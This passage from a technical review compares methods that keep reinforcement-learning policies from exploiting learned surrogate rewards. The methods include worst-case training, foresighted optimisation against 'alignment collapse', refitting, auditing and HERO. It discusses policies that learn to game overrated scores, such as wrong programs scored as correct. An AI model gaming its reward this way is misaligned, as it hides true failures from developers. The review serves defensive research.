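where χ² is the measure of distance from the base model used earlier. This is the smallest gain in the rule's average score that is consistent with ρ, in standard deviations.

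In the worked example at β = 3, the formula guarantees a pass rate of 91.7%, which equals the true pass rate. A policy that turned every ordinary failure into a pass and left exploits at 0.1% would have a guaranteed pass rate of 98.7% and a true pass rate of 99.9%. The objective therefore ranks that policy higher, although the surrogate's average score is about the same for both policies.

The protection depends on knowing ρ. As with the earlier bound, a sample that happens to contain no exploit removes the protection, and the policy goes back to maximising the surrogate's score. A deliberately low ρ is safer but keeps the policy closer to the base model. Liu and colleagues admit there is no principled way to choose ρ when the true reward is hidden. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

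In five environments, the method gave better worst-case scores than the earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, but its true scores were only competitive. Part of the older method's weakness came from undertraining the network it uses to estimate how far the policy has moved. Training that network more thoroughly improved the worst-case scores without any change to the objective.

### Can retraining keep up?

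Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the surrogate on new outputs may not be enough to limit drift. The policy's outputs become the surrogate's next training data, so the policy influences what the surrogate will reward later. Ordinary training does not account for this influence and moves the policy towards whatever the surrogate currently overrates. They argue that retraining on these outputs can then reinforce the errors the policy is exploiting, a failure they call alignment collapse.

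Retraining on correct labels should lower an overrated output's score, but it can still make things worse, mainly when the surrogate is too simple to represent the true score. For example, Reddy and Karmakar's linear surrogate gives the same score to a program that computes 2x + 4 and one that computes 2x + 5. If the policy writes the wrong one, refitting lowers the score of both, and the policy moves on to some other overrated program. If the developer discards old labels, the score of the first pair may rise again, and the policy can return to the wrong program.

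In a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, a small network learned from a buffer of 50 recent outputs. The policy first approached the best point and then drifted away from it. Collapse was much more likely when the network was too small, and using a larger one often helped, even with no other change.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds a term to the reward for the effect that an output will have on the next surrogate. With squared error and some simplification, the term is proportional to

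−(s − r) · ‖∇s‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the surrogate's weights and measures how strongly training on the output would change its own score. An overrated output therefore loses reward before the surrogate has been retrained. A cheaper version avoids using r and looks at how the last refit changed the output's score. If the score fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the policy gets a penalty proportional to 0.3.

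Both versions were tested with a 1-billion-parameter chat model, using another small language model as the source of true preferences. On questions from TruthfulQA, a judge preferred the first version to ordinary retraining in 63.2% of comparisons that weren't ties. The less demanding second version won 54.6%, which is only just distinguishable from chance. However, the first version needs the true preference for every candidate answer, and a developer who can run the rule that often could use it as the reward.

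In Reddy and Karmakar's reinforcement learning run, refitting a very simple surrogate every 25 steps was enough to prevent a collapse, which is a mild counterexample to the objection. The executed score still fell from a peak of 0.665 to 0.397, as we would expect if the refits lagged behind the policy. But it also fell in the run that used the tests as the reward, so lag can't be the only cause.

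### Labels, cost and evidence

| Method | Runs of the rule | Main extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A few hundred per checkpoint | Almost none | Follows from sampling theory |
| Refitting (Reddy and Karmakar) | 10% of outputs | Regular refits | Many searches, but one training run per reward |
| Envelope sampling (Dandapanthula and colleagues) | 8 to 256 labels, all before the main run | An extra policy optimised against the uncorrected surrogate | Clinical notes and trivia, no rule-based verifier |
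| Cooper (Hong and colleagues) | Every step | Training the reward model and writing wrong answers | Two small policies on maths |
| HERO (Tao and colleagues) | Every output | Scoring with a reward model | Two policies on maths |
| Worst-case training (Liu and colleagues) | Enough to estimate ρ | Estimating the distance from the base model | Five environments, mostly simulations |
| Foresighted training (Gauthier and colleagues) | Labels for each refit, and for every candidate in the stronger version | An extra term for each output | Toy problems and one small chat model |

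If the rule is fast enough to run on every output, HERO is the most attractive of these methods, because the rule takes priority over the learned score wherever at least one answer passes. If the rule is slow, there is a better case for refitting the surrogate on a sample of outputs, the only method here that has kept a policy close to one trained on the rule itself with a tenth of the rule's runs. Auditing then takes little extra work. The developer only has to record the surrogate's scores on the newly labelled outputs before refitting on them, since the refitted surrogate will look more accurate on those outputs than it really is. If the outputs for refitting are the top-scored ones, the audit needs its own random sample.

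Envelope sampling is suited to cases where the rule can't run during training at all, for example because each label takes a day in a laboratory. Its simpler variant, which labels the outputs of a trial policy optimised against the uncorrected surrogate, is probably worth trying first. Worst-case training is harder to recommend on its own, because the estimate of ρ is most likely to miss the rare errors that this training guards against.
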